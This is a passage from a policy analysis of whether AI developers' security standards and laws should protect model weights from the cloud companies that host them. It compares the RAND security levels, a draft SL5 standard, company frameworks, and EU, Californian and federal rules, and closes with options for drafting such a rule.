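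SL3 also restricts where the weights may be stored. At SL2, the guards at any standard cloud data centre are sufficient. At SL3, the cloud network must be reserved for sensitive data; RAND's example is Amazon's GovCloud, "not standard AWS". The machines must not run other customers' work. Every route in from a public area must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and somebody should search for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. The developer or a high-end security firm should provide the physical security, rather than the building's owner, which in a rented data centre is often the host.

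SL3 also requires that no third-party service have access to the weights. RAND presumably means that no outside company should have permission to use them, since it expressly allows weights in the cloud at this level. A strict reading would rule out any ordinary cloud server, because the host's hypervisor can read the server's memory. Habryka and Karnofsky ran into the same ambiguity between permission and physical ability.

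RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4, though "a more boutique service" might. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's machines, confidential computing to protect the weights in use, and hardware that limits all data leaving the protected area to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5% a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3,200 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, the whole area could send out only about 800 tokens a second, which one busy server can exceed. RAND says the threshold needs more research, but any limit near it would force a developer to spread a popular model across many small protected areas.

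SL4 also comes closest to covering the provider as an organisation. The developer must have a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights, and must tell employees whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if one of its own senior officials is involved in a suspicious request. RAND therefore considers disloyal executives at the developer, but not at a host. The developer must also vet its investors. RAND lists an attack in which an investor uses financial leverage to promote a partnership that gives another institution access. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and host its models, so this attack fits their position better than anything RAND says about insiders. RAND's experts gave attacks of this kind at most a 20% chance of success for criminal groups and industrial spies, and over 80% for the most capable states, but they were not rating a host that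 already had the machines.

An ordinary hosting contract could not meet the requirements of SL5. The weights must stay on an isolated network, or inside special hardware that can run the model but cannot release the weights. Armed guards must protect the site, nobody may work on the system alone, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network.

RAND describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It issues no certificates, so a developer can say it meets SL3 without demonstrating it to anyone. SL3 does call for an elite outside team to attack the system using employee credentials, and the results would be good evidence if the developer published them. The levels cover only weights, and RAND's later insight security levels add protection for methods.

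### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It is a first draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who had answered Habryka, and the security chief of Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's hosts. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

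The requirements fall on "the organization", which normally means the AI developer. The draft has no separate list of duties for a data centre operator, but an operator would have to do much of the work. The protected rooms, called Red Zones, need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, double interlocking doors and shielding against radio signals. They also need power equipment that stops anyone from inferring the machines' activity from the power line, which would remove one of the ways an operator could learn about a training run. A developer that rents its site would have to put these requirements in the contract. Suppliers would then have to pass the security terms on to their subcontractors.

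Thiergart and colleagues are much clearer than RAND about visiting staff. They sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, "including SenL-4 holders and vendors", needs a continuous escort from someone at the highest level, and the site logs everything they do. A host's technician would therefore have to pass the strictest vetting or work under escort.

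As with joint control of entry, who employs the escorts matters a great deal, and the draft doesn't specify this. If the host's own staff can hold the highest level, two of them could be alone with the machines. Accreditation has the same gap. The developer's chief security officer or a "Site Security Manager" certifies that a site meets the standard, and a manager employed by the host might certify a site that his own bosses had compromised. The draft lists as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

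The hardware rules help protect against a compute provider, though they don't mention one. They require AI chips to stop the rest of the server from reading protected memory, even if somebody has full control of that server, and to resist physical tampering. A provider's hypervisor engineer therefore couldn't read the protected memory on such a chip. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short, partly because their makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

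The draft also protects "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities", so it covers methods. A developer worried only about stolen weights and keys can choose fewer of the building rules.

The main limitation for hosting is that the protected network has no outside connections, so no public service could run on it. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research. The standard would protect a secret internal model in a rented data hall, but not the copies of Claude that answer customers from ordinary cloud regions, where most of the hosts' staff work.

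### What the other developers promise

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all host Anthropic and publish security commitments for their own models. OpenAI hosts no rivals but rents compute from several. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting unreleased models, puts the frontier developers' security at roughly SL3.

Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's levels. In the September 2025 version, the company recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because Gemini runs mostly in Google's own data centres, the staff there count as insiders however the term is defined.

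OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's because OpenAI also depends on other companies' machines. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for restricted access, supplier checks and outside security audits once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes a promise of extra safeguards for models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed", but finds the details vague or missing. The framework does not settle whether a Microsoft or Oracle engineer is an insider.

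In its Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025), Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models from "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", with stricter measures for models it rates critical. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, Amazon relies on the security of the cloud it sells as evidence that its own models are safe. That security includes Nitro, the system that keeps Amazon's operators out of customers' machines.

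xAI, now part of SpaceX, made the broadest promise. It said in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework that its security could stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor". Read literally, that includes a rival cloud company whose executives have ordered the theft. This matters because Microsoft and Oracle began offering Grok through their clouds in 2025. But xAI gave few details to support the claim, and may not have considered the companies that host its models.

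Each of these frameworks covers only the models of the company that wrote it. Google's framework commits it to protecting Gemini, but not Claude. If a Google engineer copied Claude's weights, Google would have broken its contract with Anthropic and perhaps the law, but not its own safety framework. Anthropic therefore has to rely on its own policy, its contracts and government requirements for protection from its hosts.

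### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

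Each signatory to the code has to write a scope rule, a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. The choice of security measures then depends on that goal, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the goal must include insiders and that the code lists four measures against them. One is a background check on "employees and contractors" who have or "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them.

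That wording is broader than Anthropic's because it expressly covers people who are not employees and people who do not yet have permission. It covers a host's technician only if he counts as a contractor. His employer has a contract with the developer, but most people use "contractor" to mean someone the developer hired directly. Under the code, signatories must also restrict entry to data centres to "required personnel only", which excludes visitors but not repair technicians.

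The code has no specific rule for a host whose leadership wants to steal. A signatory could name such a host in its Security Goal, or leave it out and argue that the risk is low. The detailed measures mostly protect weights, although a recital in the AI Act also suggests securing algorithms.

Regulators see much more of the evidence than the public does. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories send regulators reports on their models and keep detailed records for at least ten years, but publish summaries only if doing so is needed to reduce risks. The Commission could therefore ask Anthropic whether its goal covers Amazon's staff, and the answer might never become public.

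### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties" (Mayer Brown, 2025).

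With this wording, nobody has to decide who counts as an insider, because everyone is either internal or external. The law has the widest scope of any document discussed here, covering a host's technician, its chief executive and a spy who works for neither the host nor the developer. But its duty is one of the weakest, because it only requires a description. A developer could write that it relies on its hosts' honesty and still satisfy this part of SB 53.

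The description has some legal force once a developer has published it. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law, so California enforces that framework, not the RSP. If a developer put a disputed phrase such as "sophisticated insiders" in its legal framework, a court might eventually have to decide what the phrase meant.

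The public evidence is limited. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must send their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", but the theft counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a host quietly copied a model to study its architecture, nobody would be injured, so the developer would not have to report the theft as such an incident, even if it knew the host was responsible.

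Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it treats hosts in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

### Federal rules and proposals

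The United States came closest to regulating hosts directly in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies that wanted broad permission to run large data centres abroad had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff, regardless of who owned the models they hosted.

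The rule was meant to keep weights away from foreign adversaries. It gave the most favourable treatment to companies based in the United States and close allies, so it treated Amazon, Google and Microsoft as protectors of the weights rather than possible thieves. It might still have made it harder for a rogue technician to steal them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

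Congress has not replaced it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members had put forward by 4 December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could ask what a host's staff can access, which outsiders cannot currently find out. None of the three proposals is law, and their terms may change.

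The Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal law that Anthropic (2026) published in June, would require developers to run a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" that includes "trusted partner access controls". Developers would also have to test their defences for weights and algorithmic secrets and against insider threats, tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found, and give it detailed documents on request. They would have to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law.

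Anthropic's proposal goes further than its ASL-3 standard, which excludes threats from insiders who can reach the systems that process weights. The two are compatible only because the proposal would scale security "to the consequences of compromise", so a developer could argue that its present models don't yet need the full protection. Anthropic would also require outsiders with privileged access that they could misuse to maintain security proportionate to that access. Its example, access to versions of a model with reduced safeguards, mainly describes safety testers. But the same reasoning applies to a host that can copy the weights, because it can remove the safeguards itself.

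The table compares the answers. Where a document does not address hosts directly, the entry is an inference from its wording.

| Document and status | Provider's individual staff | Provider acting as an organisation | Methods | Evidence | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL3 (2024, guidance) | Yes, as suppliers | Unclear: industrial spies are in scope, but hosts are not discussed | No | Outside attack tests, with no duty to publish | "whose employees, code, or services could access" |
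| RAND SL4 and SL5 (2024, guidance) | Yes | Partly, through bans on third-party access and vetting of investors | No | More attack tests; controls equal to FedRAMP High | "third parties are never allowed access to weights" |
| SL5 standard (2026, draft) | Yes: strict vetting or an escort | Partly, if the developer controls the site | Yes | Certification by a company's own security officer | "vendors" need "continuous escort" |
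| Google DeepMind (2025, voluntary) | Yes for Gemini in Google's own data centres | No separate rule | Mainly weights | Google's own assessment | Levels borrowed from RAND |
| OpenAI (2025, voluntary) | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly weights | Outside security audits | No definition that settles it |
| Microsoft (2025, voluntary) | Yes for models it hosts itself | No separate rule | Mainly weights | Microsoft's own assessment | "insider threats" |
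| Amazon (2025, voluntary) | Yes for models it hosts itself | No separate rule | Mainly weights | Descriptions of its cloud security | Reliance on Nitro |
| xAI (2025, voluntary) | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, on a literal reading | Unclear | Little | "motivated non-state actor" |
| EU code (enforcement since August 2026) | Arguably | Only if the developer names it | Mainly weights | Reports and records for regulators | "might reasonably obtain" |
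| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Yes | No | A published description, with redactions | "internal or external parties" |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | No | Much as in California | Follows California's wording |
| US export rule (announced January 2025, dropped in May) | Yes, through duties on operators | No: it trusted approved operators | No | Government approval of the operator | Conditions on the data centre |
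| Anthropic's proposal (2026, not law) | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Test findings, and documents on request | "trusted partner access controls" |

### What a cloud audit shows about a host's staff

Most developers can't inspect a large provider's staff, so they rely on general audits that the provider has already passed. RAND also relies on these audits when it recommends GovCloud at SL3 and controls equivalent to FedRAMP High at SL4. The audits do provide evidence about ordinary employees.

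In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls in other areas such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is more useful because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. At a cloud company, the tests can cover background checks, entry to data centres, approval of administrator access, and how quickly departing staff lose their accounts.

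ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited firm checks that a company identifies its risks and has a system for controlling them, then returns at least once a year during the certificate's three-year life. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and explains which of the standard's listed controls it uses. A certificate is therefore better evidence of how well the company organises its security than of what a particular engineer can access.

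FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, is more prescriptive. An independent assessor tests the provider against a long list of controls from the government's main catalogue, and monitoring continues after approval. The High level is for systems whose failure could do severe damage, and its controls include screening staff and limiting their access. But it doesn't require two people to approve every sensitive command. Thiergart and colleagues include that control in their draft and consider it most important for work on protected models and their keys.

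Auditors usually test samples, which works well for finding careless habits but not for finding a rare crime. If a provider approves 5,000 requests for sensitive access in a year and an auditor examines 25 at random, the auditor has a 0.5% chance of picking the one request that was part of a theft. If ten requests were part of it, the chance of picking at least one is still only about 5%. The auditor would also have to notice that something was wrong with the paperwork.

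Audits provide much less evidence about a provider's leaders than about its staff. The provider's managers describe the controls, supply the records and pay the auditor, who tests whether staff follow the managers' rules. Auditors have long recognised that senior managers can override controls that work well against everyone else. If a director approves a false maintenance job and the technician follows the procedure, the auditor may record that the control worked as designed.

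Microsoft's record shows that these approvals have limits even when no executive is dishonest. Its cloud services held all three kinds during the 2023 email intrusion. In August 2025 ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the Defense Department mentioned escorts for staff without clearances, but not that some of the engineers were in China. That was the most important fact about the staff, and it was missing despite the plan's detail and the department's formal approval process.

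### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under a principle they call shared responsibility. Amazon says it handles security "of" the cloud while the customer handles security "in" the cloud. On a rented virtual machine, Amazon secures the hypervisor and everything below it, and the customer secures the operating system and everything that runs on it. Amazon is therefore at fault if a technician tampers with the server, while a developer who leaves a storage folder open to the internet is at fault for that.

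The division is sensible for assigning work, but the customer relies on the host for every control on the host's own staff. A developer can keep its encryption keys elsewhere, insist on an enclave, or read the audit reports, but it normally has no right to interview technicians or walk through the data centre unannounced. It is also unclear under the principle who protects the customer if the host's leadership is the attacker, because the principle is based on the assumption that both companies want the customer's data to stay safe.

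A developer can see even less when the host resells the model through its own platform. According to its Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies a developer's model software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and the developer has no access to them. Amazon has a good reason for this design, since it stops companies such as Anthropic from reading what Amazon's customers type. But unless Anthropic has negotiated different terms, the design also keeps its security staff out of the accounts where Amazon runs Claude, so they have to rely on Amazon to tell them who has accessed those accounts.

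## Whether a standard should cover compute providers

A standard covers a compute provider if the developer promises that neither the provider's staff nor the provider itself could take the weights. If the standard leaves the provider out, the developer relies on contracts, courts and the provider's own interests instead. The developer may still guard against theft by the provider and would treat it as a serious incident, but doesn't promise to prevent it.

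### The case for coverage

The argument for covering hosts has five premises:

1. Weights are at most as safe as they are at the weakest host.
2. Some hosts are the developer's rivals.
3. Stealing a model becomes more valuable as models improve.
4. A state can act through a host.
5. A public promise should mean what its readers take it to mean.

Habryka started *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* from the claim about the weakest host, and the claim is slightly too mild. Every extra host is another chance of theft, so the total risk is higher than the risk at the worst host alone. If the hosts' risks are independent and host *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

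*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

To take invented figures, four hosts at 0.2% each and a fifth at 2% give a total of about 2.8%.

But this assumes that every host holds the same weights. A developer that keeps its newest model at two well-guarded sites loses only an older model if weights are stolen from the fifth host. Which host is weakest also depends on the thief. A criminal gang might find it easiest to break into a small cloud, while the host whose executives are most likely to order a theft may have excellent security.

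Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all compete with Anthropic, so the premise about rivals is true. Rivalry mainly gives a motive to executives and ambitious staff, since a technician who wants money can sell the weights whether or not his employer builds models. Even executives have a reason not to steal the weights, because a large and healthy cloud company would probably lose more than it gained.

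The premise about value has the best support. In June 2026, Amodei called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic has also begun to withhold its strongest models, which weakens the argument that a host has no need to steal what it can buy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its skill at hacking, but the more widely available Fable 5 has the same weights and stricter filters. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic kept an even stronger model, which it calls Model 2, for its own staff, and thezvi thinks the theft of that model would be "extremely bad".

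According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argued in August that the incentive to steal weights will grow for another reason, which is that checking customers' identities, keeping records of their requests and blocking distillation all make it harder to use a model without safeguards by other means.

A state can act through a host. Controls on the host's staff would stop some of the people a state recruits, but not a government that controls the whole site. The risk of state involvement is therefore a stronger reason to limit where a developer sends its weights than to promise to protect them from the state once they are there.

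The premise about promises supports being clear about whom a security policy covers, which a developer can do without covering compute providers. Habryka said he didn't particularly care about Anthropic's security commitments and cared about "the RSP meaning anything at all". He expected the policy to have little influence on Anthropic's priorities, and wanted that to be widely known so that people would push for governance that didn't depend on companies holding themselves to their own rules. Anthropic could satisfy this premise completely by stating openly that it doesn't defend against its hosts.

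Together, the premises make a good case for covering a host's individual staff now and a weaker one for covering its leadership, though the case for covering leadership gets stronger as models improve.

### The case against

The most important objection to covering compute providers is Karnofsky's, which is based on the purpose of ASL-3. The standard exists mainly to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other small groups. If Microsoft's executives stole Claude, they would have strong reasons to keep the copy secret and well guarded, so terrorists would be little closer to getting it.

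The argument works for a compute provider's executives but not for its technicians. A technician who steals weights out of anger or for money may publish them or sell them to anyone, which is what ASL-3 is supposed to prevent. Even a standard concerned only with terrorism should therefore cover the provider's staff.

The argument may also soon stop holding for executives. Karnofsky said that theft by a host could matter more at higher levels of capability, and Anthropic's policy treats automating AI research as one such level. Anthropic estimates how close that level is with CoBench, which tests how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A company that stole such a model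 could use it to build stronger ones without any of the developer's controls.

Another objection is that large hosts already guard models of their own. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX do, so they know how to supervise people who work near valuable weights. But this also makes it easier for them to meet a standard, because a host that escorts technicians around its own models can do the same around a customer's. The objection doesn't apply to executives, who would be stealing for the company, or to specialist clouds that have never had a frontier model to guard.

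The most practical objection is that making a promise no developer can keep weakens all of a developer's other promises. Anthropic admits that neither it nor any other frontier developer can reliably stop sophisticated insiders. Habryka himself had long considered Anthropic's security commitments "unrealistically aggressive". Companies usually rewrite promises they can't keep, and readers learn to expect this. thezvi no longer takes such documents literally, and expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Readers who expect this of security promises may also expect it of promises about biological weapons.

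A developer can avoid that problem by promising what it can do now and setting a public goal for the rest. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when it said in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", which it had removed from its promise eight days earlier. A goal like this is more honest than a promise the company expects to break, though Anthropic gave no date and didn't mention hosts.

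Finally, detailed rules, such as lists of names and controls, go out of date much faster than descriptions of what a person can do. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and it concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rule written in November 2025 that named Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not have covered SpaceX six months later, but a rule about anyone who can read or change a machine that holds the weights would have applied to SpaceX's staff on their first day.

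Vague rules have a different weakness. Anthropic now asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks who decides whether an argument is strong. Without a trusted outside judge, the developer decides. Such a rule will never go out of date, but it won't stop a developer from doing something it badly wants to do.

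### Whether weak security could be useful

Habryka wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world. The discussion under his post included two reasons for doubt. A developer might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a training run if competitors could steal the result, which would slow the race to build stronger models. And if a company were building models in secret, bad security would act as a "poor man's auditing agreement", because others could steal the weights and check whether the models threatened national security.

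Inspecting a model by stealing it gives the thief the model itself, permanently and without safeguards, when an inspector only needs to know what the model can do. Only those who are good at stealing can inspect models this way, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

Weak security at compute providers would also slow some developers more than others. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so it faces less risk from a host than Anthropic does. Weak security would probably help developers that own their data centres and any host willing to steal, and it is far from clear that it would slow the race as a whole.

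Better ways to inspect a developer are now available. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. An evaluator can examine a secret model without keeping a copy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said they agreed with Amodei, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

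### Six ways to write the rule

A developer or a legislature could deal with hosts in at least six ways:

1. Exclude named hosts. The developer says openly that it doesn't promise to withstand, for example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Cover staff only. The promise covers rogue employees and small groups of colluders, but not a theft that the host's leadership orders.
3. Cover both from a stated capability level. Once a model passes the level, the developer promises to withstand the host's staff and its leadership.
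4. Exempt hosts in a shared safety regime. The developer doesn't treat a host as a threat if both companies have to follow the same enforceable safety rules.
5. Publish evidence for each host. The developer drops the list of attackers and shows what would stop a theft at each company that holds its weights.
6. Put duties on the host by law. The host itself has to protect its customers' weights and prove that it does.

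Anthropic suggested the shared regime in its policy in February 2026 and has kept it since, as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. Once models can automate AI research, it recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, strong enough to stop the most capable attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Anthropic also bases its recommended security for models that could help design new biological weapons on the strongest attackers outside such a regime.

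The reasoning is that the policy exists to prevent catastrophes. If Google had to apply the same safeguards to a stolen copy of Claude that Anthropic applies to the original, the theft would devastate Anthropic's business but add little danger for everyone else.

A serious gap in that reasoning is that a company that secretly broke the law to get the weights might also hide them from the regime's inspectors and run them without the required safeguards. The exemption makes sense only if inspectors could find a model the company never declared. In any case, no such regime exists, so no host would qualify for the exemption today.

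The table applies the six drafts to four kinds of host. The rival host resembles SpaceX, whose contracts with Anthropic let either side leave on 90 days' notice.

| Draft | Cloud giant with its own frontier model | Direct rival that can end the contract in 90 days | Small specialist cloud with no model | Site under a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude named hosts | Honest, but leaves out technicians as well as executives | Honest, but leaves out the host with the clearest motive | Sensible: the host isn't named, so the promise still applies | Poor: naming the company doesn't deal with the government |
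| Cover staff only | Sensible for present models | Leaves out the main worry, its leadership | Sensible, though the owner may also be an engineer | Poor: the government can give the company orders |
| Cover both from a capability level | Sensible for executives, too late for technicians if the level is high | The same, and the rival may want the methods much sooner | Poor below the level, because its staff are the main risk | Sensible above the level if the rule counts orders from the state |
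| Exempt hosts in a shared regime | Sensible for executives if inspectors can find hidden models | Sensible if the regime outlasts the contract | Backwards: a host with no model may stay outside the regime | Poor unless the government is bound too |
| Publish evidence for each host | Sensible if the host allows inspection | Sensible if the evidence includes a plan for leaving | Sensible, though expensive for a small company | Sensible: the evidence will usually show that weights shouldn't go there |
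| Legal duties on the host | Sensible | Sensible: the duties can outlast the contract | Sensible if the cost is bearable | Weak: local law may override them |

The open exclusion is much better than an unclear promise, and it was Habryka's first choice. Its flaw is that excluding "Amazon" excludes everyone from the chief executive to a night-shift technician. The developer could instead exclude only thefts that the host's leadership orders or approves, but that would be the same as the rule that covers only staff.

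That rule works well where a provider's leadership is unlikely to steal. It is harder to apply to a small cloud whose founder also maintains the servers, because it depends on separating the staff from the company. When the provider is a direct rival, the rule also leaves out its leadership, which has the most to gain from theft and has less to lose once either side has given notice to end the contract.

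Under the draft with a capability level, the developer picks the level, but no single level can suit both technicians and large cloud companies. Theft by a technician is dangerous as soon as a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is the danger ASL-3 already addresses. Theft by a large cloud company becomes comparably dangerous much later, perhaps when the model can automate AI research. Using the later level for both would leave technicians outside the promise for years, while using the earlier one would commit the developer to stopping theft by cloud companies before it is able to.

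The exemption for a shared regime gives the strangest result, because it could require a developer to treat a specialist cloud as a threat while trusting a rival that has more to gain from theft. This would happen if the regime applied to frontier developers but not to the cloud. Extending it to every company that hosts frontier weights would fix the problem.

Only the draft that requires the developer to publish evidence for each host gives a usable answer in all four cases. The developer has to show who could copy the weights at each site and what would stop them, without first deciding whether a technician counts as an insider or a rival counts as a corporate spy. If it can't show this for a site under a hostile government, it keeps the weights away from that site. The drawback, which thezvi raised about strong arguments, is that the developer would judge its own evidence unless an outsider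 did.

A law can bind a host that refuses to cooperate. Amazon or Google might reject inspections requested by a customer that is short of computing power, but would have to accept them from a regulator. The federal rules Anthropic has proposed include fines for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These rules would mainly apply to developers. If they also covered hosts, an engineer whose boss ordered him to copy a customer's model could safely report it.

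The drafts also work better together. A developer could cover staff now, add the leadership at a higher capability level and require evidence before any host receives weights. The rule could be as short as this:

> We protect model weights from everyone we have not authorised to read them, including our hosts' staff. If a model can automate AI research, we also protect its weights from the hosts themselves. We send weights to a host only after an outside assessor has published who at that host could copy them and what would prevent it.

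The first sentence distinguishes people by whether they have permission to access the weights, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind when he associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access. It can make sense to promise protection against Amazon's engineers but not against some of Anthropic's own, because a developer's researchers need access to the weights to do their jobs and a host's staff normally don't. The developer can therefore aim to give the host's staff no usable access.

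A developer could probably keep this part of the promise at a few dedicated data halls, with escorts for technicians and hardware that hides memory from the host. Promising the same across dozens of ordinary cloud regions would be risky before anyone has tested them. No developer could keep the promise in the second sentence today on a rival's machines. In practice, that sentence would limit where the most dangerous models can run until a host's leadership can no longer access them.

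Anthropic has started to separate its models in a similar way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. A scope rule could require such clusters for any model above the higher level and specify how much control a host may have over them.

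### What an auditor would need to see

An assessor who reads only the developer's policy can't tell whether it works on somebody else's machines. For each host, the assessor would need:

- a register of every copy of the weights, showing the model, the building and the building's owner
- the names or roles of everyone who can read or change the machines, and of everyone who can grant that access
- the key server's own record of each key it has released, and proof of who runs that server
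- the results of attack tests that start from a technician's job, an engineer's job and an executive's authority
- every current exception to the normal rules, with the reason and the date it ends
- the contract terms on inspection, subcontractors, notice and the deletion of weights.

The assessor can check some of these records against each other. If each running copy needs its own key and the key server has released 1,010 keys for 1,000 registered copies, somebody has to explain the ten extra keys. This check works best if the developer runs the key server, because a host that runs it could alter both records.

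Exceptions need close review, because a strict rule with many exceptions may protect little. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An assessor could also ask each host for proof that the nine controls Anthropic required of its partners in 2025 work.

An assessor can't prove that a host's executives will never order a theft, so it is more useful to measure how many people would have to take part and whether evidence would survive somewhere the host can't delete it. If two engineers could copy the weights and erase the logs, the developer is relying on the host's honesty. The executives would have much more reason to hesitate if the theft required 15 people from two companies and would be recorded by the developer's own cameras.

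The assessor also needs access to the provider's facilities. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic can read its contracts and logs but has no right to enter Amazon's data centres unless Amazon agrees. Musk's support for embedded evaluators could help, because SpaceX is both a developer and a host. An evaluator inside SpaceX could examine how the company separates Grok's researchers from the machines it rents to Anthropic, if SpaceX included its hosting business in the evaluator's remit.

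Reviewers may also lack independence from compute providers. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but the rule doesn't mention the companies that host its models. A firm that earned most of its income from Google could therefore review a report that covers Google's data centres. Anthropic's proposal for federal law includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which The Decoder describes as a way to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. The same system could check evaluators for ties to hosts.

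Confidentiality may be harder to solve. Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports to honour contracts with third parties, so a host could insist on a secrecy clause that keeps facts about its staff out of the public version. Outside reviewers would see more than the public, but Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate AI research. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request a review earlier, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

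Publishing everything would help thieves, so the public version can leave out camera positions and network details. It should still disclose, for each host, who holds the keys and whether staff can read the weights while the model runs. It should also disclose whether an outside team has tried to steal the weights from inside the host and, if so, how far the team got.

### When the developer adds a host quickly

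Hosting arrangements can change faster than security standards do. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which shows that SpaceX signed its contracts with Anthropic in May 2026 and began increasing the available capacity that month. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that most of the capacity would serve Claude subscribers. A direct rival's machines therefore probably held Claude's weights within weeks of the signing.

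If a developer lists excluded hosts by name, the list is out of date as soon as a contract with a new host begins. The developer has then promised to withstand attacks by that host and may already be breaking the promise. It will be tempted to add the name afterwards, as a small correction. Excluding "compute providers" in general avoids the breach, but it also lets a rival become a host without the developer having to tell anyone.

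A rule that covers staff applies to the new host immediately, although vetting people and arranging escorts may take months. A rule that applies only above a set capability level is easier to manage, because the developer can send older models first and hold back the strongest until the site is ready. An exemption for hosts in a shared regime should begin only when the new host has joined. Legal duties should begin before the weights arrive.

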